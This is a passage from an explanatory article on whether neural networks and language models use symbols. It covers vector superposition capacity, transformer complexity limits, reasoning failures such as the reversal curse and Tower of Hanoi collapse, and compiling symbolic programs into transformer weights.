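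Frady and colleagues found that the same formula predicts the accuracy of several vector symbolic architectures, including Plate's, so the choice of binding operation matters little here. Capacity grows in proportion to vector length. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) recommends storing at most 25 items in a vector of 256 numbers, 50 in one of 512 and 100 in one of 1,024. Vocabulary size matters much less. Ten times as many words would raise the largest false match only from 0.72 to 0.80. According to *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Plate concluded that the number of known items can grow exponentially with vector length without loss of accuracy.

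The calculation assumes that the vectors are random and independent, that all stored items are equally strong, and that the reader has an exact copy of each candidate. Trained models don't meet these conditions. Related words have similar vectors, which makes false matches more likely, but training can also push apart the vectors that a model needs to distinguish. So the figure of 100 isn't an estimate of how many words one activation can hold.

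### Clean-up

Noise does no harm as long as Plate's clean-up memory, or something like it, replaces the result with the right stored item. This step matters more than you might expect from a noise level of 0.16. If you unbind one of 100 stored pairs, you get the right item plus scrambled remains of the other 99, which together are about ten times as long as the item. The remains barely affect any single dot product because they spread over 4,096 dimensions, but an operation that uses the whole vector would be working mostly with noise.

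Neural networks can use ReLU for a kind of clean-up that takes less computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

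When five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, activating one gives a score of 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero. Subtracting 0.31 from every score before applying ReLU would remove the neighbours' scores too, but it would also reduce the correct score to 0.69.

Sparsity helps because most of the damage occurs when several features are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with two features stored in one number, where one feature adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. ReLU recovers either feature perfectly when it is active alone. If both are active, the result is 0, the same as if neither were. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are active in only 1 of 10,000 cases, and the ReLU readout explains 99% of each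 feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on information that the network could recover in one step.

Clean-up can't restore information lost when vectors are added. With three feature vectors at 120 degrees to one another, ReLU recovers the active feature perfectly when only one is active. But if all three are equally active, they add up to zero, the same as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

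### How many features can a layer read at once?

The estimate for random vectors describes a typical case. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked what width guarantees that the features can be read correctly for every combination of k active features out of m. If the network reads each feature with a dot product, it needs a width roughly proportional to k² log m. With a suitable non-linear method, k log(m/k) is enough.

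The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the interference terms have the same sign. With 4,096 dimensions, 64 overlaps of 1/64 then add up to 1, as much as the signal itself, whereas with random signs they typically add up to 1/8. To keep the worst-case total below a tolerance ε, you can make each overlap smaller than ε/k, which takes a width proportional to k². Garg and colleagues proved that no other choice of directions allows a much smaller width.

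They also proved that adding a bias and a non-linear function to each dot product, as a feed-forward neuron does, hardly helps. ReLU helped a great deal in the two-feature example only because that readout was allowed to fail whenever both features were active. The non-linear method that needs less width searches for the smallest set of feature values that could have produced the activation. A transformer layer doesn't do this, so the k² limit is probably more relevant to what a single layer can reliably read.

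A layer can still represent a very large number of features, as long as only a few are active at once. Sharing a vector limits how many symbols a model can use together much more than it limits how many it can represent in total.

### Computing takes more room than storing

A network also has to combine the features it stores, for example to detect that "cats" and "subject" apply together. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that combining features requires much more width than storing them. A layer of width m can store exponentially many features if few are active at once. But a network with a fixed number of these layers and a few bits per weight can compute at most about m²/log m pairwise combinations if its design has to work for any list of combinations, because the weights have to specify the list and each layer has only m² of them. A network designed for one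 particular list might exceed this limit by using a shortcut.

Errors also build up when one computation feeds another. Hänni and colleagues proposed following each computing layer with a correcting layer that restores a clean representation. This doubles the network's depth and uses layers that could have done other work. They have so far only sketched the proof.

Training may not find such solutions even where they exist. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which a network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply ReLU to 100 features. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported a network that seemed to do better than handling 50 features and ignoring the other 50. But the advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed an unintended mixing of the features from the task, and a network trained in the usual way, to minimise squared error, ignored half of the features. Ferreira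 da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, and the network learned a shared code in which each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. Whether a network computes in superposition can therefore depend on how errors are penalised during training.

### What trained language models store

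Language models pack their vectors closely. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the output layers of four families of open models, which have to distinguish over 50,000 tokens with at most a few thousand dimensions. The vectors overlapped about as much as the paper's theory predicts, with squared overlaps shrinking in proportion to 1/width. If interference from this overlap is what limits the models, their prediction error should shrink at the same rate. According to Shi and colleagues, the fitted exponent of width was −0.91, close to the predicted −1. This agreement doesn't establish that interference causes the errors, because wider models have other advantages.

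Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can reproduce from one vector. They left the model unchanged and adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book with at least 99% accuracy. Its ability to predict English accounts for part of this, but it also reproduced 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

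That is far more than the 100 items calculated above for a vector of the same length. The researchers fitted the vector to one text instead of adding up fixed codes, and they used the whole network to decode it. In the accuracy test, the model also received the correct earlier tokens at each step. The vector is therefore closer to a compressed file than to a set of symbols that the model could rearrange.

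A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each has 32,768 bits, enough for at most about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Llama-3.2-1B has vectors of this size, and Kuratov and colleagues estimate that it used about 2,100 to 2,300 bits, or 7% of the limit. Systems that learn to compress any text, instead of searching for the best vector for each text, typically store only about ten tokens per vector without loss. The main obstacle in practice is therefore finding a code that the network can both write and read, and the size of the vector matters less.

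### A fixed number of layers

Even with perfect storage, a transformer's fixed number of layers would limit what it can compute in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal, among others, compared transformers with threshold circuits, which consist of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that transformers with limited precision can't solve anything outside TC⁰ in a single pass.

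*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting. But most complexity theorists think it excludes some kinds of state tracking, such as working out the final order of five cups after any number of swaps. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is probably outside it as well. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ excludes these problems, so the limit on transformers depends on a widely held conjecture.

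The limit concerns inputs of every length, and a deep model may never reach it on the problems people give it. You can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 rounds for about a million. A model with enough layers for 20 rounds could handle sequences of about a million swaps if it learned this method in training.

### What written steps add

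A model can also write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. After each swap, it could write the new order of the cups. Each step then needs only the latest order and the next swap, however many swaps there are in total. The model also runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so sequential computation grows with the length of the text.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed how much this helps. The answer depends on the number of steps, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) brings together the known results:

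- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and each number has a fixed precision, the model stays within AC⁰, a class even weaker than TC⁰.
- If the number of steps can grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.
- With unlimited steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

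Writing out a token also works as clean-up, because later steps read back its exact embedding. If the model picks the wrong token, later steps read back the wrong embedding just as exactly. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not whether ordinary training finds them.

### Long texts and deep structures

Attention keeps earlier tokens in separate positions instead of adding them all into one vector, but the tokens still interfere with each other by competing for attention. Suppose the right token's match score is 10 points higher than every other token's. Softmax gives it 96% of the attention if there are 1,000 other tokens, 18% if there are 100,000, and 2% if there are a million. To keep the same share, its lead must grow by 2.3 points each time the text becomes ten times longer.

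Dhayalkar argues that attention spread over many positions blurs bindings together. This does less harm when the other tokens' values are unrelated, because they largely cancel out and the right value remains faint but readable. With 100,000 other tokens, the right value would still be about 70 times as strong as the average of the rest. If many of the other values are similar, they add up and drown it out.

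Nested structures eventually run into the limit on bits. Imagine a tree with two branches at every point and a 0 or 1 at the end of each branch. At depth 15 it has 32,768 ends, exactly as many as there are bits in a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers. At depth 16, no code of any kind can give every such tree a different vector. (A tensor product representation runs out of room much sooner, because its size multiplies with each level.)

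A computer's memory is also finite, but a program that copies a tree piece by piece works for trees of any depth. If it runs out of memory, you can add more without changing the program. A transformer can do something similar by copying text token by token, but not inside a single activation, because the activation's size is fixed before training begins.

### What exact symbols lack

One advantage of sharing a vector is that damage has gradual effects. In the standard computer code for text, "c" and "b" differ by one bit, so a single error can turn "cats" into "bats". By comparison, suppose each item in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a code of 4,096 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the codes of 50 items are added together. According to Frady and colleagues' formulas, randomly flipping the signs of 10% of the numbers in the sum would reduce readout accuracy only from almost 100% to about 99.8%. Computers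 achieve similar robustness with error-correcting codes, which also spread each piece of information over many bits.

Distributed codes also let a network apply what it has learned to similar cases. Elhage and colleagues mention this as one reason for networks to represent features as directions. If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" have a dot product of 0.7, a neuron that learns to respond to "cat" will respond to "dog" with 70% of the strength, even if the training examples never mentioned dogs. With arbitrary symbols, such as entries 4,512 and 9,031 in a list, what the network learns about one does not carry over to the other.

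But the same overlap makes "cat" and "dog" easier to confuse. In the sum of 100 vectors, "dog" would outscore a stored "cat" about once in 160 attempts, while a particular unrelated word would do so only once in several hundred thousand. The same vectors can't both keep symbols perfectly separate and let a network generalise automatically between them. The network will tend to confuse similar symbols, which is often acceptable in conversation but not in algebra, where x₁ and x₂ must stay distinct however similar they look.

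Finally, continuous codes make learning easier. Networks learn by adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, which requires the output to change gradually as the weights change. Swapping one symbol for another is an abrupt change. Picking the highest-scoring item causes the same difficulty, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice unchanged and so doesn't indicate how to adjust the weights. Softmax avoids this by giving every item a nonzero share, but it therefore never completely excludes the wrong ones.

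## Do failures on reasoning tasks show that symbols are missing?

A pocket calculator that can multiply 12 by 7 can also multiply 13 by 8, whatever the numbers stand for. Language models, however, have often failed when researchers changed only the names, numbers or word order in a problem. Some critics conclude that the models have no symbols. Their argument rests on two premises:

1. A system that computes with symbols doesn't fail when only the names, numbers or positions change.
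2. Language models do fail when only these things change.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. But the first premise is doubtful, because a system with symbols can fail for other reasons. It might translate a question into the wrong formula, store a fact under only one of the names in it, or occasionally make a mistake in a long calculation. Whether the second premise is true depends on which models you test, and most of the best-known failures come from models that newer ones replaced long ago.

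### Familiar words in new combinations

In 2018, Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. In one test, the training data contained many combinations such as "walk twice", but "jump" appeared only by itself. The recurrent networks of the time correctly translated at most about 1% of the new commands containing "jump".

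Kim and Linzen's COGS (2020) requires a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some test sentences use words in new combinations, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that transformers scored 96–99% on ordinary COGS sentences but only 16–35% on new combinations.

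These failures look less serious now. SCAN has only a handful of verbs, so a network can learn each one as a special case. According to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), transformers became almost perfect on the "jump" test when researchers added more verbs. The paper's own experiments suggest that COGS had a similar flaw, with too few different noun phrases in the structures it tested. This fits Li and Webb's finding that networks learned content-independent rules only with a large vocabulary. *Type Diversity* doesn't claim that enough variety would make transformers perfect, or as good as people.

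In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported a much more positive result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained an ordinary transformer on many small tasks and changed what the words meant from one task to the next, so memorising meanings didn't help. On new tasks, the network combined words about as accurately as people did. The same method solved over 99% of the SCAN problems with "jump" and the COGS problems with words in new positions. But it failed completely on outputs longer than those in training and on some new sentence structures.

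Redhardt and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that larger networks and more data can be enough for compositional generalization, as long as the training tasks cover enough of the possible combinations. In the networks that succeeded, a linear probe could also read the separate parts of a task from the activations.

So a network without built-in symbols can learn to recombine words, but it needs much more training than a symbol system would. A program with a rule for "twice" can apply it to "jump" immediately, however few verbs it has processed.

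### A compositional code that fails on new combinations

If networks store fillers in roles, as McCoy and colleagues found, a network that has learned to process "hedgehog" as a subject should also be able to process it as an object. But McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may build compositional codes only for the combinations in their training data.

They illustrate this with word2vec, a 2013 model that learned one vector for each word. Its vectors approximately obeyed

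king − man + woman ≈ queen

although later work questioned how reliable such results are. Nothing in word2vec's design forces this equation to hold, because the model is just a table of vectors that training adjusts. If "queen" had never appeared in training, its vector would have stayed at an arbitrary starting value. The other words' vectors would still have had their structure, but the equation would have failed for "queen".

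This also explains why their test on unseen pairs doesn't contradict the COGS results. The pairs were new to the formula but not to the network, so the test shows that the network's code is regular across familiar combinations, not that the network can extend it to new ones.

Transformers aren't simple tables, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. You could test it by taking a network that fails on "hedgehog" as an object and replacing its activation with the one the formula predicts. If the network then answered correctly, that would show it can use the code but didn't build it for the new combination. If it still failed, the problem would be in the later layers.

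Another possibility is that the parts interfere with one another. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trained models on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands in SCAN, while keeping the total number of examples the same. Models trained on fewer distinct commands had more overlap between their vectors and did worse on new combinations. Within a single model, the amount of overlap also helped predict which combinations would fail. These are correlations, so they don't establish that the overlap caused the errors.

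### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models often learn a fact in only one direction. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers also trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B". When asked about B, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

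*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For instance, "Fido is a dog" doesn't tell you which dog someone means by "a dog". A fair test of the reversal curse therefore needs a relation with a proper inverse, such as wife and husband.

Failing even a fair test doesn't establish that a model lacks symbols. A printed phone book consists entirely of symbols, but it's hard to find a name from a number in one. Berglund and colleagues also found that models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. The difficulty is therefore with facts stored in the model's weights, and it doesn't show that the model lacks symbols in its activations.

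One simple explanation is that the model never learned that the relation has an inverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained only on forward facts scores the correct reversed answer no higher than the wrong ones.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, showed that this can't be the whole explanation. They trained small transformers on facts about one group of invented people in both directions, so the networks had plenty of examples of reversal. For a second group, they gave each fact in one direction and tested the other. When each person had a single embedding, the networks generally learned to reverse facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (a correct first choice scores 1 and a correct second choice scores ½). When each person had a two-token name,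 like a first name and surname, accuracy was 0.0%.

Wang and Sun propose two causes. The first is inconsistency. The network represents a person one way when it reads the name in its early layers and another way when it is about to produce it in its later layers, which would be a failure of stable identity. The second is entanglement, where learning about one person also changes the representations of people with similar names.

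To see how entanglement works, suppose that two names activate the hidden units of a feed-forward layer by amounts α and β, and that the layer turns these into the concept vectors a and b. A training step then changes a by

Δa = −η(α · α)gₐ − η(α · β)g_b

where η is the step size, and gₐ and g_b are the directions in which moving a and b would increase the error fastest. The second term is the part of the correction for b that affects a. If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (1, 0, 1), then α · α is 2 and α · β is 1, so the correction for b counts half as much as the correction for a itself. With no shared units, the second term would disappear.

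When Wang and Sun made their networks predict a person's internal vector instead of the name, the networks began to reverse facts. Deeper networks did worse, as did networks trained on people whose names overlapped more. Giving each name its own entry in a special memory layer helped a lot, but only in networks that also predicted vectors. These results are good evidence that poor binding can cause the reversal curse. But the networks were small, and Wang and Sun had to specify where the concept vectors were, so we don't know whether GPT-4 failed for the same reason.

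### Binding errors in images

Some failures in models that process images also look like binding errors. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (Campbell and colleagues, 2024) examined models that can describe complicated photographs but make mistakes when they count a few simple shapes. A model can find a red object among green ones by colour alone, but to find a red square among red circles and green squares, it must track which colour goes with which shape. On this second task, the models' accuracy fell as the number of objects grew.

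People make similar mistakes when they see a picture only briefly. So these errors are evidence of interference between objects, but they don't imply that a system has no symbols, unless they also imply that people have none.

### School maths with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant statement. Here are the scores of four of the models, in per cent:

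| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The second column is the fairest test of symbols because only the names and numbers change, and its drops are small. Ivanova and colleagues argued that the comparison should allow for chance in the original 100 questions as well as the new ones. A score of 87% on 100 questions, for example, is uncertain by about 7 points either way. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under those assumptions, but defend their test.

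Changing numbers affected the models more than changing names. The new numbers also led to more three-digit answers, which might have made the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the two models they checked were nearly perfect at adding numbers of that size.

The irrelevant statements lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, a shopper buys supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview wrongly reduced every price by 10%, then added the reduced prices correctly.

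In both cases, the models applied the rules of arithmetic correctly to the wrong formula. This is a serious weakness, but a calculator would give the same wrong answer if someone typed in that formula. The models failed to identify what was relevant. School maths problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so models may have learned to use every number they are given.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) contains a better example of content overriding a rule. In a well-known type of puzzle, four people and their supplies have to cross a river in a boat that can carry 100 kg. The researchers raised the limit to 300 kg, so that everyone could cross at once. Claude 3.5 correctly calculated a total weight of 290 kg and wrote that this was within the limit, but still gave a solution with five crossings. It seems to have followed the familiar solution instead of the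 numbers.

Newer models handle such changes better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) repeats several of these tests on the same 100 questions. Only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when researchers added distracting context, and the stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro still performed well on planning problems after researchers disguised them.

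### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, using four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves), but models began to fail at around eight disks (255 moves), and accuracy soon fell to almost zero.

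Near this point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. This result matters most for the question of symbols, because the models no longer had to find a solution, only to follow explicit rules.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were flawed. He made three main objections:

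- **Output limits.** A list of moves for 13 disks would take more than the 64,000 tokens allowed, and models sometimes said that they were stopping early to save space.
- **Impossible puzzles.** In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, there is no solution, but the researchers counted these cases as failures.
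- **Programs instead of lists.** When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs in a revised version. The first doesn't explain the main result. At Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. The models also made their first wrong move early, typically around move 40 of 255. A list cut short to save space would still have been correct up to the point where it stopped. The programs are also weak evidence, since solutions to this puzzle are common in textbooks and online.

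Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so output length wasn't a problem, but the model still struggled once there were about eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work.

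A small, constant error rate could explain why performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses so suddenly. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. Because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, its chance of a perfect solution falls quickly:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

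*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Researchers asked models for the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, and accuracy fell with the number of moves in the way expected if small errors accumulate. The errors needn't come from random sampling of tokens, since Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when it always chose the most likely token. But accumulated errors can't explain why some models failed at River Crossing after about four moves.

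On this account, the models may well have the right symbols and rules but apply them imprecisely. But the results count against the stronger claim that the models execute rules exactly, as a computer does. Newer models have the same weakness on other tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on chains of reasoning without tools. At depth 15, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 10 problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6. At depth 127, each solved 3 out of 100.

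### What a high score leaves open

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it is risky to infer a permanent limit from a low score. The test consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

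We can't conclude from the 0.5% score that language models lacked symbols, or from the 62.7% score that they acquired them within six months. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% on another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the software around it.

Success on new combinations doesn't prove that a system has a compositional code either. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which artificial agents invented messages to solve a shared task. Some agents handled unseen combinations even though the parts of their messages had no strongly consistent meanings. New agents found these messages harder to learn than compositional ones, a difference that the task scores didn't reveal.

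## How can explicit symbols be built into a network?

You can write a symbolic program and calculate weights that make a network run it. Such a compiled network needs no training, and its designers don't have to search it for symbols because they know what every number in it stands for.

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, built one for a template-filling task. Here is a typical prompt:

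```
Q M N V R S A R S V M N Q F G V J K L A
```

Q marks the start of a question and A the start of an answer. In the example, the question M N V R S has the answer R S V M N, so the task is to swap the strings on either side of V. The new question is F G V J K L, and the right answer is J K L V F G. The letters mean nothing, the strings vary in length, and the network gets only one example.

### One rule, from program to weights

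Smolensky and colleagues wrote the program in their own Production System Language (PSL). A production is a rule with a condition and an action, and classic symbolic AI used lists of such rules to model human thinking. In PSL, each token position has variables that record its symbol, its region (such as the new question), its field (such as the string before V) and whether it comes first in that field. One group of rules computes these values for the prompt, and another generates the answer.

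Suppose the network has just written J, the first letter of the answer. Slightly simplified, the rule for continuing a string is:

- Condition: the symbol before position n matches the latest symbol and belongs to the new question, and position n isn't the first in its field.
- Action: write the symbol at position n next, and give it the same field.

A compiler translates this rule into instructions for a query-key-value machine, a purely symbolic version of a transformer. The condition becomes a query and a set of keys, and the action becomes a value. The query at J is "previous symbol J, previous region new question, not first". Each position's key lists its own values for the same three variables:

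| Symbol in the new question | Previous symbol | Previous region | First in its field? | Matches with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | V | New question | Yes | 1 |
| K | J | New question | No | 3 |
| L | K | New question | No | 2 |
| A | L | New question | Yes | 1 |

A second compiler turns the instructions into weights. Each variable has its own block of numbers in the vector, with a 1 for its current value and a 0 for every other possible value, so the dot product of a query and a key counts the matching variables. The network attends only to a perfect match, which here is K.

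Next, it doubles the retrieved value and adds it to the vector at the current position. The symbol block now contains a 1 for J and a 2 for K. Finally, the network performs a clean-up step, as it does at every layer, that sets the largest number in each block to 1 and the rest to 0, which leaves K.

After L, no position matches all three variables, so other rules apply. They find that V followed this string in the example's answer, then copy V from the new question.

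The whole vector is a tensor product representation (TPR), with variables as roles and their values as fillers. The blocks make the vector easy to read, but Smolensky and colleagues show that the same method works when every variable is spread across all the numbers, provided that the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that the same is true of the filler vectors.

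### Computable, but not necessarily learned

The full program has 29 rules, each with its own layer. Smolensky and colleagues tested the compiled network on four kinds of problems, with 1,000 of each kind. They also trained ordinary networks on about 280,000 problems that had one, two or four strings of one, two or four symbols each.

| Network | Familiar kinds of problem | New symbols | Strings of seven symbols | Seven strings |
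|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained transformer | 99.97% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 22.5% |
| Trained transformer with attention layers only | 99.9% | 0.7% | 71.2% | 33.5% |
| Compiled network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The transformers were trained on the "new" symbols only in very short copying problems, and they almost never used them successfully in a template. What they had learned about the task was tied to particular symbols. Large language models with no special training did better, but GPT-4, the best of them in 2024 tests, solved only 75 of 100 problems.

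The comparison favours the compiled network because its designers knew how the problems were constructed. Its rules work only if no symbol appears twice in the same question or answer, so a formula with two pairs of brackets needs a different symbol for each pair. The network also isn't quite a standard transformer. One of its rules looks ahead in the prompt, which a language model's attention can't do, and each new position starts with the previous position's whole final vector instead of just a token.

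Smolensky and colleagues stress that their result concerns what transformers can compute, not what they learn. It doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who allowed that a network could implement a symbol system. But it makes the idea precise enough to test. For instance, if a trained model used the rule for continuing a string, one of its heads should attend to K after the model writes J.

PSL can express any computation, not just templates, using five rules for each instruction of a Turing machine. It can do this because the compiled network can repeat a group of layers as often as necessary, whereas a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers in each pass.

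### RASP, Tracr and ALTA

Weiss and colleagues had introduced a language for programming transformers, RASP, in 2021. A RASP program transforms whole sequences, using operations that correspond to attention and feed-forward layers. To reverse "abcde", for example, it needs two layers:

1. Every position attends equally to all five positions and averages a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The result is 0.2, and the feed-forward layer takes its reciprocal to get the length, 5. It then subtracts the position's own number, counting from 0, and 1 more. Position 0 gets 4, position 1 gets 3, and so on.
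2. Each position attends to the position with the number it has just computed and copies its letter.

The compiler Tracr turns such programs into weights. Its main purpose is to test interpretability tools on networks whose workings researchers already know. *Tracr* (2023) says that the compiler will probably never be able to produce a full language model.

One obstacle is size. For functions of several variables, Tracr builds a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values. To recognise 10,000 five-letter words, it would need 26⁵ entries, or about 11.9 million. ALTA, a later language from Google DeepMind (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), uses rules instead, so it needs only one rule per word. ALTA programs can also contain loops. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) reduces the number of weights further, for instance by storing each yes-or-no variable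 as a single number.

Shaw and colleagues also used ALTA to study why networks fail to learn programs they could run. They wrote a program that solves SCAN, the test in which early networks could rarely combine "jump" with "twice". A transformer can therefore represent a solution, even though those early networks failed to learn one.

They also trained networks on the intermediate steps of a program as well as its answers. This was sometimes enough for a network to learn the intended method, but not always, and they proved one reason why. If you can delete part of a program without changing any of its answers on the training data, some of the compiled network's weights can change freely without affecting those answers. For example, if the training data never contain "thrice", they don't determine the weights for that word. Even after perfect training, the network's response to "thrice" then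 depends on chance or on other biases in the learning process.

### Adding a circuit to a finished model

Researchers have also put compiled programs into existing language models. Two projects, from 2024 and 2025, used training to connect the program to the model. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication without training to two small models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The models' own vectors have no unused directions, so the circuits use extra numbers appended to each vector.

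These models also rescale the vector before every layer, by a factor that depends on all its entries. A stored 7 could therefore become 0.7 or 70. Sah stores a fixed reference number next to each value. Rescaling changes both by the same factor, so their ratio still gives the right value.

Granite correctly solved 99.2% of problems with numbers of up to six digits, and Qwen solved 100%. With ordinary fine-tuning on 12,800 examples, they solved only 42% and 62%. These results come from a preprint by a single researcher. The circuits can't divide, and they add an exact calculator beside the model's own representation of numbers without making that representation more symbolic.

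Other projects have compiled processors and a file system into Qwen models, according to *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026). In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), leading language models wrote the weights of small game-playing networks directly. One of these networks used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and many of its units worked like on/off switches. But every model scored higher when it wrote an ordinary program for the same game. There's often little reason to turn a program you already know into a network.

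### Separating variables from values

Compilation requires someone to write the whole program. A more flexible approach is to build in one aspect of symbol processing and have the network learn the rest during training.

The TP-Transformer, which Schlag and colleagues proposed in 2019, builds roles into attention. After an attention head retrieves a vector v, it computes a role vector r from the current token and multiplies the two number by number. If v = (3, 2), the role (1, −1) gives (3, −2) and the role (−1, 1) gives (−3, 2), so the same content has different codes in different roles. A head in a standard transformer doesn't automatically record what role its content plays. However, the TP-Transformer's learned role vectors don't have to form a small set of clearly separate roles.

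Webb and colleagues went further with the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, from *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (2020), which keeps variables and values in separate parts of an external memory. Each entry pairs a value vᵢ, which encodes an item the network has seen, with a key kᵢ, which serves as a variable. For a new item z, the network computes

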